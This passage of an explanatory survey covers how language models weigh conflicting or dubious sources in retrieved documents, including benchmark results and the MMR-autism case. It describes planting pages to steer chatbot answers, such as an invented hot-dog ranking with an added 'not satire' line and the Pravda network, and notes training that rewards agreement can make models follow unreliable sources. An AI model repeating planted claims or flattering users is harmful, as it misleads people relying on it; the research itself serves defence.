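With one fake article among five documents, Llama 2 and Llama 3 both answered less accurately than with no documents at all. Adding credibility scores to the prompt helped Llama 3 but made Llama 2 even less accurate. CrAM did better than dropping low-scored documents, but only by 1.8 and 4.5 points.

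That advantage seems to depend on the scores being imperfect. With perfect scores, dropping the fake article would leave the four Wikipedia passages, and the models did about as well with those as with CrAM, or better. On a second set of questions, though, CrAM with perfect scores beat the passages alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that the fake articles sometimes revealed the right answer by denying it, for example by claiming that Einstein, not Roentgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Real misinformation may offer fewer such clues.

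GPT-3.5 produced its scores by reading the documents, so the scores reflect content as much as source. CrAM also handles close scores badly, because it always gives the lowest-scoring document a value of 0, however good that document is. Scores of 10, 10 and 9 become 1, 1 and 0, just as scores of 10, 10 and 1 would, and the chosen attention heads then give the third document no weight.

CrAM also requires access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside developers. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility without human labels, then either adjusts the model's attention, if the model is open, or writes "low", "medium" or "high" in the prompt, if it is closed.

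### Taking a weighted vote

A vote makes the influence of each source explicit. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system that works like this:

1. It separates the documents by source, and a language model answers the question from each source's documents alone.
2. A program changes any answer that the documents don't support to "I don't know", and groups together answers that mean the same thing.
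3. Each source votes for its answer with weight Nw − 1, where w is its estimated reliability and N is the number of sources. The answer with the highest total wins.

The system estimates reliability by running the truth-discovery loop described earlier on a set of practice questions.

In one example, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* begins. Three of the six sources have no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and one, with a reliability of 0.89, gives November 2017. The votes for 2018 have weights of 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, while the vote for 2017 has a weight of 4.34. The weighted vote therefore picks November 2017, the correct date, which a simple majority vote would have missed.

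Querying every source in a large collection would take a lot of computation, so the system goes down the list from the most reliable source and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 artificial sources, this cut the amount of text processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to estimate the reliability of three real sources, by having GPT-4o-mini check their claims against articles from Google News:

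| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual share of true claims | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Breaking-news account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians were easy cases. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, had already examined all of their claims in the test, and Google News may have returned some of those fact checks. The news account was harder because fewer articles covered its recent posts. Hwang and colleagues expect similar trouble with specialized subjects. They also point out that if someone hacks a reliable account, it keeps its high weight until the next update. Their method, like any truth-discovery method, can also give high weight to sources that share the same error.

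*ConflictRAG* (2026) notes that documents disagree for different reasons. If the facts have changed over time, its system favours the latest document and mentions the change. If the documents express opinions, it presents all of them with their sources. It ranks the documents only for factual contradictions, using scores from a language model for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency.

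The system decides how much each quality counts from how much the documents differ on it. Let p_ij be document i's share of the total score for quality j, and m the number of documents. The weight of quality j is proportional to

$$1+\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},$$

which is 0 when all the documents score the same. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that a hospital's page scores 0.9 for authority and 0.3 for specificity, while a quack's page scores 0.6 and 0.9. The documents differ more in specificity, so specificity counts 6.5 times as much as authority. If only these two qualities were involved, the quack's page would come first, and it costs a quack nothing to add invented details. *ConflictRAG* itself warns that the consistency score may favour a mistaken majority, and reports that it added only 2.1% to accuracy.

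### Which sources models follow without being told

Many systems use none of these methods and give the model several documents with their sources named. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues measured how 13 publicly downloadable models respond in this situation. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

The researchers used 373 invented people, places, products and other entities to keep the models' existing knowledge out of the results. They made 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differed in a single fact, such as a person's date of birth. Both versions were plausible and appeared as plain tables so that writing style could not matter. The sources were also invented, and included newspapers, government agencies, named individuals and social media users.

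The model read both tables and chose between the two versions, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to A, first without sources and then with A attributed to source x and B to source y. The source preference is the difference:

$$SP=P(A\mid x,y)-P(A\mid \text{no sources}).$$

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the content of A or B. The team also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

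All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named people and social media users. In the ranking across all models, government came first, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Every model also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

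This ranking is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for who knows about the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They don't claim that the models' ranking is right, and they note that institutions can be wrong when marginalized individuals are right.

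The models also seldom indicated that a question couldn't be answered. In another version of the test, they could choose "Can't be answered". This was the only sensible choice when two equally plausible facts came without sources, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%.

### When a weaker source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users, and gave the users' version of the fact an advantage in one of three ways:

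| Change | Average shift in preference | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| A second user posts an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media, in all models |
| Both users are named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media, in all models |

The models reacted almost as much when the same user repeated a table, which adds no evidence, as when a second user gave an identical one. They barely reacted to the second user's name alone, so they were mostly responding to repeated text. Repetition affected them even when the repeated table had no source.

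The researchers told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

These models are older and smaller than the best current ones. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested newer systems on a related question in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026). In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree, and the model can see how often each was right in the past. They swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. Separately, they varied whether reports came from independent observations or the same one.

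| Model | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |

GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record every time, but whether reports were independent barely affected its answers. GPT-5.4 did nearly the opposite. None of the 13 models in the study moved by more than 50 points on both measures. These disagreements had no correct answer, so the study measured what influenced the models, not how often they were right. But a model that ignores independence can still make the mistake in the earlier example of six copied pages, however well it weights each source.

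### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, on 1,500 conflicts and left the original unchanged. Each conflict came in two versions, one without repetition and one in which one of the tables appeared twice. The copy learned to answer the repeated version as the original model had answered the version without repetition.

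Write f for the original model's probabilities, g for the copy's, U for the prompt without repetition and R for the prompt with it. Training lowers

$$0.2\,D\big(f(U)\,\|\,g(U)\big)+0.8\,D\big(f(U)\,\|\,g(R)\big),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second, which counts four times as much, penalizes it for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

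The team trained the model on newspapers and named individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating an unsourced claim that contradicted a government agency had shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points, and this shift fell by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. The model's original preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of it. When the repeated claim came from a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

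The remedy preserves the model's original preferences, sensible or not, so it still needs a model that already favours the right sources. The repeated tables were also exact copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment, though not in a real system, where copies are harder to spot. A campaign that had a language model reword its article for each of a hundred websites would leave no exact copies, and nobody has shown that the fine-tuned model would resist it.

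The fine-tuning may also overcorrect. Afterward, the model treated two users with identical tables more like two users named above one table. This is right if one user copied the other, but if both checked the fact independently, the model should give their agreement more weight.

### Planted pages

Thomas Germain's invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists is a good test of all these methods. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account of writing the article in 20 minutes. He put himself first and filled the other places with made-up reporters and real ones who had given permission. The chatbots that repeated the ranking sometimes noted that it might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire" to the article. For a while afterwards, they seemed to take it more seriously.

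The ranking appeared in answers within 24 hours, and companies don't retrain their chatbots every day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search, although Schneier's title describes this as poisoning training data. The relevant defence is therefore weighting documents at answer time, which would have helped very little.

But nothing else on the web discussed the subject. In a weighted vote, a lone source wins with any weight above zero. Hwang's system goes down its list of sources until it finds some with relevant documents, so it would eventually have reached Germain's website however low its score. In Shen's method, a single document forms the largest consistent set by itself because nothing contradicts it. A search engine would also rank the page highly for that question, since no other page answers it. CrAM can't compute a value for a single document, because the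 highest and lowest scores are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero.

These methods all compare documents with one another, but a model that has only one document must judge whether to believe it at all. It can do this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model puts the chance that such a championship exists at 1 in 100 before reading the page. If the website's reliability is 0.6, the page multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 1.5%. Even a reliability of 0.9 raises it only to 8.3%. But if the model starts from even odds, as a plain vote in effect does, the same page makes the championship 60% or 90% probable. The starting estimate affects the result more than the website's reliability does, and it has to come from knowledge of journalists and eating contests rather than from a score for the website.

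A developer could instead forbid answers that rest on a single unrated site. This would have stopped the hot-dog ranking, but it would also stop a chatbot from reporting who won a village chess tournament if only the club's website gives the result. A compromise is to give the answer, say that it comes from one personal website, and let the user judge it.

Thin coverage is also central to a more serious dispute about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots were repeating the network's false claims. Academic researchers replied that gaps in coverage explain much of the effect, because chatbots draw on the network's pages mainly when reliable outlets have published little on the subject, not because the network has gained a general influence over them.

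The two findings can both be right. Reliable outlets don't write about most of the stories that a propaganda site invents, so an audit based on those stories will tend to test chatbots on subjects that lack reliable coverage. It can record a high rate of repetition even if the network seldom affects answers to the questions people normally ask. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing how often chatbots repeat the network's claims on well-covered subjects and on neglected ones.

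If the network's pages are displacing good ones, lowering their weight should bring the good ones back. If there are no good pages, lowering the weight changes nothing until it reaches zero, and even then another site that has copied the story may take the network's place. A single careful article from a reliable outlet could help more, because there would then be a good source to weight above the others.

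## Testing whether a model acts on what it knows about sources

A careful article can outweigh bad ones only if the model gives it more weight. A test has to measure separately whether the model recognizes the better source, whether recognizing it changes the model's answer, and whether the answer changes by the right amount.

Suppose a medical site with reliability 0.9 and a forum with reliability 0.6 disagree on whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the odds start even, the Bayesian formula gives the medical site's answer a probability of 86%. A model that names the medical site as the better source but still gives each answer a 50% chance isn't acting on what it knows. If another model gives the medical site's answer 99.9%, it does use the difference in reliability but exaggerates it. A tester who looked only at which answer each model picked would mark the second model correct and couldn't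 tell why the first one failed.

### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the documents for the SMeL Test (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). It imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan-fiction site and rambling conspiratorial texts with no named source. The documents described government agencies, crimes and disasters that don't exist, so the models being tested could not answer from memory. In one pair, an encyclopaedia article puts an invented disability institute's budget at $11 billion, while a mother in a fan-fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

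The test has three tasks:

1. Ignoring a dubious source. The model gets a factual question and a single untrustworthy document that answers it, along with 15 irrelevant web pages. It should say that it doesn't know.
2. Resolving a contradiction. A reliable document and an unreliable one give different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
3. Filtering a summary. The model summarizes a subject from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with a fact of its own. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

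In all three tasks, the prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The error rates below come from the August 2025 revision and are averages over the three worst sources (4chan, fan fiction and the unattributed texts).

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
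| o3 | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

On the first task, every model had an error rate above 35% with every source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still answered from 4chan 37% of the time and from fan fiction 71% of the time.

All the models in the table except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. The figures clearly support this on the contradictions task, where GPT-4o made at least two and a half times as many errors as any other model. On the other two tasks, only Gemini clearly beat GPT-4o, and o3 was worse than GPT-4o at filtering summaries.

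In the first two tasks, o3 nearly always chose the reliable figure when it also had a dubious one, so it could tell the sources apart. But when it had only the dubious figure, it repeated it almost every time. The invented hot-dog ranking got into chatbots' answers in the same way.

Gemini's written reasoning shows the same gap. In one case, the reasoning included an early statement that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source" and a plan to use the story with caution. The draft then included grants for local projects, and the final summary included a Climate Resilience Grant Program that appeared only in the story.

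Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site considered unreliable, and inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, compared with 9% on the invented documents. But most of these errors were refusals to choose, a much milder fault than repeating fan fiction. Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which the test counts as an error. In explaining one refusal, it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that the documents disagreed about Colin Powell's shirt.

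The first task is also scored strictly, since only abstaining counts as success. A model that gave the budget but said the figure came from a fan-fiction story would presumably fail, although its answer would mislead nobody. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the error rates don't describe current chatbots.

### Recognizing a better record and using it

Besides exchanging track records, Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model recognized the better record. In one of their 500 scenarios, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One has been right in seven of eight verified earlier cases, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record. They asked in a separate conversation which location the evidence supported better, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

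If the observers support answers A and B, the effect of exchanging their records, or swap effect, is

$$\Delta=P(\text{model picks B}\mid \text{B's observer has the better record})-P(\text{model picks B}\mid \text{A's observer has the better record}).$$

An effect of 0 means the records don't change the model's choices. An effect of 100 percentage points means the model always sides with the observer who has the better record.

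Eight of the 13 models identified the better record at least 98% of the time, but their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified the better record every time, but their swap effects were 100 and 6.3 points, respectively.

Misreading the records doesn't explain the small effects. For the older Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was 0.7 points, and it was still 0.7 in only the scenarios where the model had identified the better record both before and after the swap. Changing which report came first had a far larger effect, shifting this model's choices by 44 points in favour of the later report.

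The contrast between the Qwen models and GPT-6 Sol may be partly due to how the researchers ran them. The Qwen models answered without writing out any reasoning, while GPT-6 Sol and the other models the researchers accessed over the internet ran on their companies' default settings.

It is also hard to say how large the effect should be. No record proves where the binder is, so Zhang and colleagues don't mark these choices right or wrong. If the observers differed only in their records, a sensible reader would side with the one with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. A reader who gave some weight to other details might switch less often, especially since eight cases is a short record. An effect of exactly zero is harder to defend, because the researchers kept the quality, timing and independence of the reports constant during the swap.

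Some scenarios had a right answer because a trusted check established the fact. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered every such scenario in the main set of 300. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have rated the three models equally, although they use track records in completely different ways.

### Independent reports and copies

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues complicates the earlier finding that GPT-6 Sol's choices barely depend on whether reports are independent. They always used two messages from two messengers and changed only whether the messages came from one original observation or two. This shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0.

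GPT-6 Sol can therefore take independence into account. In the first experiment, the observers' records also varied, and they alone shifted its choices by 94 points. That may have left little room for anything else to affect its choices.

Qwen3.5-27B almost ignored track records, but it distinguished copied reports from new evidence rather well. Its choices shifted by 2.0 points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second messenger passed on the same observation, and by 58.7 when a separate observation was added. Other models did worse with repeated reports, which shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction, although a repeat is no evidence for or against a claim. Sensitivity to one kind of evidence therefore doesn't predict sensitivity to another, and developers have to test each separately.

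### Giving the model a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. They added different material to the prompt, just before the question, and measured the swap effect across all 500 scenarios. The table shows the results in percentage points for the two larger models:

| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
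| The relevant facts again, in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organized as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, to not count repeats of the same evidence as independent support, and to not let the order of the text alone decide the answer. It did not indicate which answer to choose. Adding the rule to the ledger raised the swap effect by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other, while organizing the facts as a ledger made little difference by itself.

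The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, identified the better record in about 86% of cases, but its swap effect never rose above 0.6 points. The rule did raise the effect of a separate observation on its choices from 36.2 to 58.2 points, so an instruction can evidently change how a model uses one kind of evidence without changing how it uses another.

### How far a hint should move an answer

A swap effect only reflects which answers a model picks, so it can't show whether the model trusts a source the right amount. Testing that requires probabilities and a correct value to compare them with.

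Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", where X was not necessarily correct, and replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog" in other versions. They ran each question up to 500 times with each hint and without one, then used the answer frequencies to calculate how much each hint changed the log-odds of the model choosing X.

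The correct change follows from the earlier formula for sources that err at random among several false answers. Here there are three, so a source of reliability r names X with probability r if X is right and (1 − r)/3 if X is wrong. If p is the probability the model gave X without the hint, the odds on X after the hint should be

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}.$$

Taking logarithms, the hint should change the log-odds of X by

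$$\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The correct change depends only on the source's reliability, not on the question or on what the model thought before. A hint from a source that is right 75% of the time should add ln 9, or 2.20, while a hint from one that is right 25% of the time should add nothing, because that source is guessing. Below 25% the change should be negative, because the source is wrong more often than a guesser, and a hint from a source that is never right rules X out.

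The dog's hint added about 2.4 to the log-odds in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.1 in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. By the formula, these changes would be correct if the dog answered 79% and 73% of exam questions correctly, respectively. The models distinguished between the professor and the dog to some extent, since the professor's hint had a larger effect. But a friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's.

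Much of the variation in how far a hint moved a model's answer came from the questions. If the dog's hint moved the answer to a question a long way, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models tested. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict a model's response to one source fairly well from its responses to the other two on the same question.

They then stated the source's accuracy outright, using nine values from 0% to 100%. Both Qwen and Gemma still moved towards X when the stated accuracy was 25% or even 0%. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the correct change in log-odds rises by 5.89, from −1.85 to 4.04. The actual change rose by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models thus responded much too strongly to useless sources, and their responses varied far too little with reliability.

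A model that doubted the stated accuracy should have ignored the hint, not followed it. Doubting a stated accuracy of 0% would be reasonable, because someone who gets every question wrong must know the answers. The models could reject an answer when the prompt ruled it out directly. When a professor said that the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. They apparently failed to work out that a hint toward X from a very unreliable source is a reason to reject X.

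Warnings reduced the effect of hints but did not eliminate it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44 on average in both models. When Guo and colleagues placed hints inside a mock search result, adding a warning not to trust it reduced the effect by about 1 to 2 units.

The results show that a model can write out its reasoning, as all of these did, and still give a hint far too much weight. These models have only about 2 to 3 billion parameters, because the experiment needs too many runs to be affordable with large ones, so the results don't show that GPT-6 Sol would trust a hint from a dog.

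### How much a track record is worth

The right amount of trust also depends on the length of a source's record. A website that got six of eight checked claims right and one that got 600 of 800 right look about equally reliable, but a few new errors should lower trust in the first much more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models make this distinction when they predict coin tosses. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give heads on the next toss a probability of

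$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% estimate that the next toss will be heads. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

To measure the weight, they gave a model old evidence followed by m new tosses, and varied the share of heads in each. They estimated how strongly the final prediction depended on the old share, a, and on the new share, S. The weight is then

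$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

If the old share matters four times as much as the share in 16 new tosses, the old evidence counts as 64 tosses. For an ideal observer, w equals the actual number of old tosses.

The nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were often far off. When the old evidence was a list of 64 tosses, the models treated it as worth between 20 and 53 tosses. When it was a summary of the same tosses ("48 heads and 16 tails", for instance), they treated it as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

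A source's track record has the same form as a series of coin tosses, since each checked claim is right or wrong. Suppose a newspaper got 48 of 64 claims right and then only 4 of the next 16. An ideal observer's estimate of its reliability falls from 74% to 65%. A model that gives the old record the weight of only 9 claims lowers its estimate to about 44%, while one that gives it the weight of 151 lowers its estimate only to about 70%. The models that Li and colleagues tested could make such errors about newspapers too, although the tests covered only coins.

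The remedy was to have the model first write out the number of heads and tails. It then gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form. But the model relied on the number it had written even when it had miscounted. A developer who wants a model to use track records properly should probably give it the counts, instead of a percentage or a long list of past articles.

### How to run such a test

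A developer can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Invent the disputed facts, so that the model can't answer from memory. Write two versions of each case, with the sources' records exchanged, and vary the order of the reports.
2. Ask in a fresh conversation which source has the better record. Include some equal records, because a model may always name a winner. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but never recognized equal ones.
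3. Ask the disputed question in another fresh conversation. Calculate the swap effect using only the cases in which the model identified the better record.
4. Ask multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and state different accuracies for its source, including chance and below. Compare the change in log-odds with ln((K − 1)r/(1 − r)), where K is the number of options.
5. Add newly checked claims to a source's record, and see whether the model's trust changes as much as the length of the old record justifies.
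6. Repeat the test with irrelevant text added to the prompt, and with a trusted check that settles the dispute. The irrelevant text shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the results. The trusted check shows whether the model can follow the case at all.

The fourth step needs many runs. For a single question on which the model is evenly divided, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.45 with 20 runs, as large as the average effect of the malicious hint. With 200 runs, it falls to 0.14. Averaging over many questions reduces it further.

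### Missing ability or unused ability

A model that identifies the better source and then ignores it may lack part of the ability to judge sources, or it may have the ability but not use it. The distinction matters for how developers should respond and for whether judging credibility is AI-complete.

Several results suggest that models have abilities they don't use. A short rule made the two larger Qwen models use track records they had previously ignored, without further training. Writing out the counts corrected the weight models gave to old coin tosses. In the SMeL Test, o3 preferred reliable figures when it had a choice.

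But the recognition question is easier than the real task, because it directs the model to compare the observers' records. In the real task, the model has to realize unprompted that the records matter, and then decide how much. The rule also tells the model that they matter, so it may have made up for missing judgement instead of bringing out judgement the model already had. This could be tested by applying the rule to cases in which the better record shouldn't decide the matter, for example because that observer was never near the binder. A model that still sided with the observer with the better record would be following the rule without understanding it.

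A model can also know which source has the better record without knowing how much better it is. Qwen3.5-27B nearly always ranked the records correctly, but it got both exact counts right only 54.5% of the time. A model can't weight a source correctly if it doesn't know the source's record, and for Qwen3.5-9B neither the facts nor the rule was enough. Both failures look more like real gaps in ability, at least when the model answers without reasoning.

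Training can also teach a model to override a correct judgement. Guo and colleagues showed this with a small model and 800 artificial questions. They first taught it to respond correctly to two sources, one right about 47.5% of the time and the other only guessing, and it learned to ignore the guesser. The researchers then rewarded it equally for agreeing with either source, and it began to follow the guesser too. People who rate chatbots' answers may similarly reward agreement with the user, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why Qwen and Gemma trusted the dog.

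## Checking a claim when the source's record does not settle it

A model that weighted every source correctly would still accept some false claims, because reliable sources make mistakes. To catch those mistakes, it has to examine the claim itself and look for other evidence.

### The paper that linked a vaccine to autism

In February 1998, The Lancet, one of the world's most influential medical journals, published a study by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues. It linked autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. By then, according to the medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, vaccination rates in Britain had fallen sharply and measles had broken out.

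Suppose a developer in 1998 had given The Lancet a reliability of 0.95, an invented but plausible figure. The Bayesian formula would have given a 95% probability that the vaccine causes autism if the developer had started from even odds, and 16% if the developer had started from a 1% chance.

Yet a careful reader could have doubted the paper on the day it appeared. It described only 12 children and did not properly compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. *Vaccine Safety* explains that the evidence for a link was the children having received the vaccine close to the time of their diagnosis. But signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get this vaccine anyway. The order of the children's symptoms also didn't fit the paper's theory, in which gut inflammation came before any effect on the brain.

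Within a year, researchers had published studies that contradicted the paper, according to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*. In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer revealed in the Sunday Times that Wakefield had taken money from a lawyer who was suing vaccine makers, and that he had hidden in the paper how selectively he chose the children. Neither the journal nor his co-authors had known about the money, which *How to Improve Research Funding in Academia?* puts at about $670,000. Ten of the 13 authors then withdrew the claim. Nobody has replicated the findings, and a 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found no link.

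Source weighting would have corrected the model's estimate fairly soon, provided that the model also read the new studies. If the model started at even odds, one contradictory study in an equally reliable journal would bring the probability back to 50%, and a second would bring it down to 5%. But this method gives a study of 12 children as much weight as a study of 657,461. It also barely responds to the retraction. If The Lancet had been right in 950 of 1,000 papers, reclassifying one of those 950 as wrong would lower its record from 95% to 94.9%.

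People can miss a retraction too. *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval* describes a case in Rimini, Italy, in which a family claimed compensation for a child's autism. In 2012, two years after Wakefield's paper was retracted, the court's expert cited it in support of the family. The family won, but lost on appeal.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that she might have. A fixed source weight captures only some of them:

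| Kind of evidence | In the MMR case | Does a fixed source weight capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Twelve children and no proper comparison group | No |
| Agreement from other experts | Later studies found no link | No |
| Ratings and credentials | A doctor at a respected hospital, in a famous journal | Yes, if the weight comes from ratings |
| Interests and biases | Money from a lawyer suing vaccine makers | Only lasting ones, such as who owns a newspaper |
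| Track record | The journal's earlier papers | Yes |

Credentials and track record, the two kinds of evidence that a fixed weight captures best, favoured Wakefield's paper. The other three kinds counted against it, although his financial conflict of interest did not become public until six years after publication.

Goldman thinks laypeople will usually struggle to judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are beyond them. They can sometimes judge indirectly, by noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. But he warns that a quick, polished speaker may only be a skilled debater. Kubsch (2026) observes in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that language models' fluent prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is, so the warning applies with more force to their text. The MMR paper was easier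 to judge than most, because anyone can understand that 12 children is a very small sample.

For agreement among experts, Goldman gives a proof that refines the earlier treatment of copied reports. Let H be a claim, X the event that one expert accepts it, and Y the event that a second expert does. Their combined effect on the odds of H is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

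If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, and her agreement adds nothing. The same is true if she accepts 80% of his claims regardless of whether they are true. But if she accepts 80% of his true claims and only 40% of his false ones, her agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second opinion is therefore useful even when it isn't fully independent, as long as the second expert is less likely to agree with the first when he is wrong.

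By this standard, much of the press coverage of Wakefield's claim was worthless as evidence. *How to Improve Research Funding in Academia?* reports that about a third of the coverage gave only his side. A newspaper that repeats a claim without checking it would have done so whether or not the claim was true.

When discussing interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs. If the gap does reflect bias, favourable conclusions from company-funded studies are weak evidence, but unfavourable ones are strong evidence. A source then can't be given a single weight, because the right weight depends on what it concludes.

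Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repair worked. Scores based on past accuracy rely on the same idea. Goldman concedes, though, that a layperson will only occasionally know the records of the experts in a particular dispute. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

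He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and some later philosophers are gloomier. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts won't reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgement, and that assessing the issue herself is hardly promising either. A language model has read much of what the experts have read, so it may be able to use their arguments directly where Goldman's layperson could not.

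### Lateral reading

Fact-checkers judge unfamiliar sources for a living. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates, and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information on social and political questions.

One task involved the website of the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the two groups' sites by superficial features such as fonts and footnotes, and a number of them decided the breakaway group was more reputable. Historians mostly read scholarly work, where editors and reviewers check the footnotes, but nobody does this for a website.

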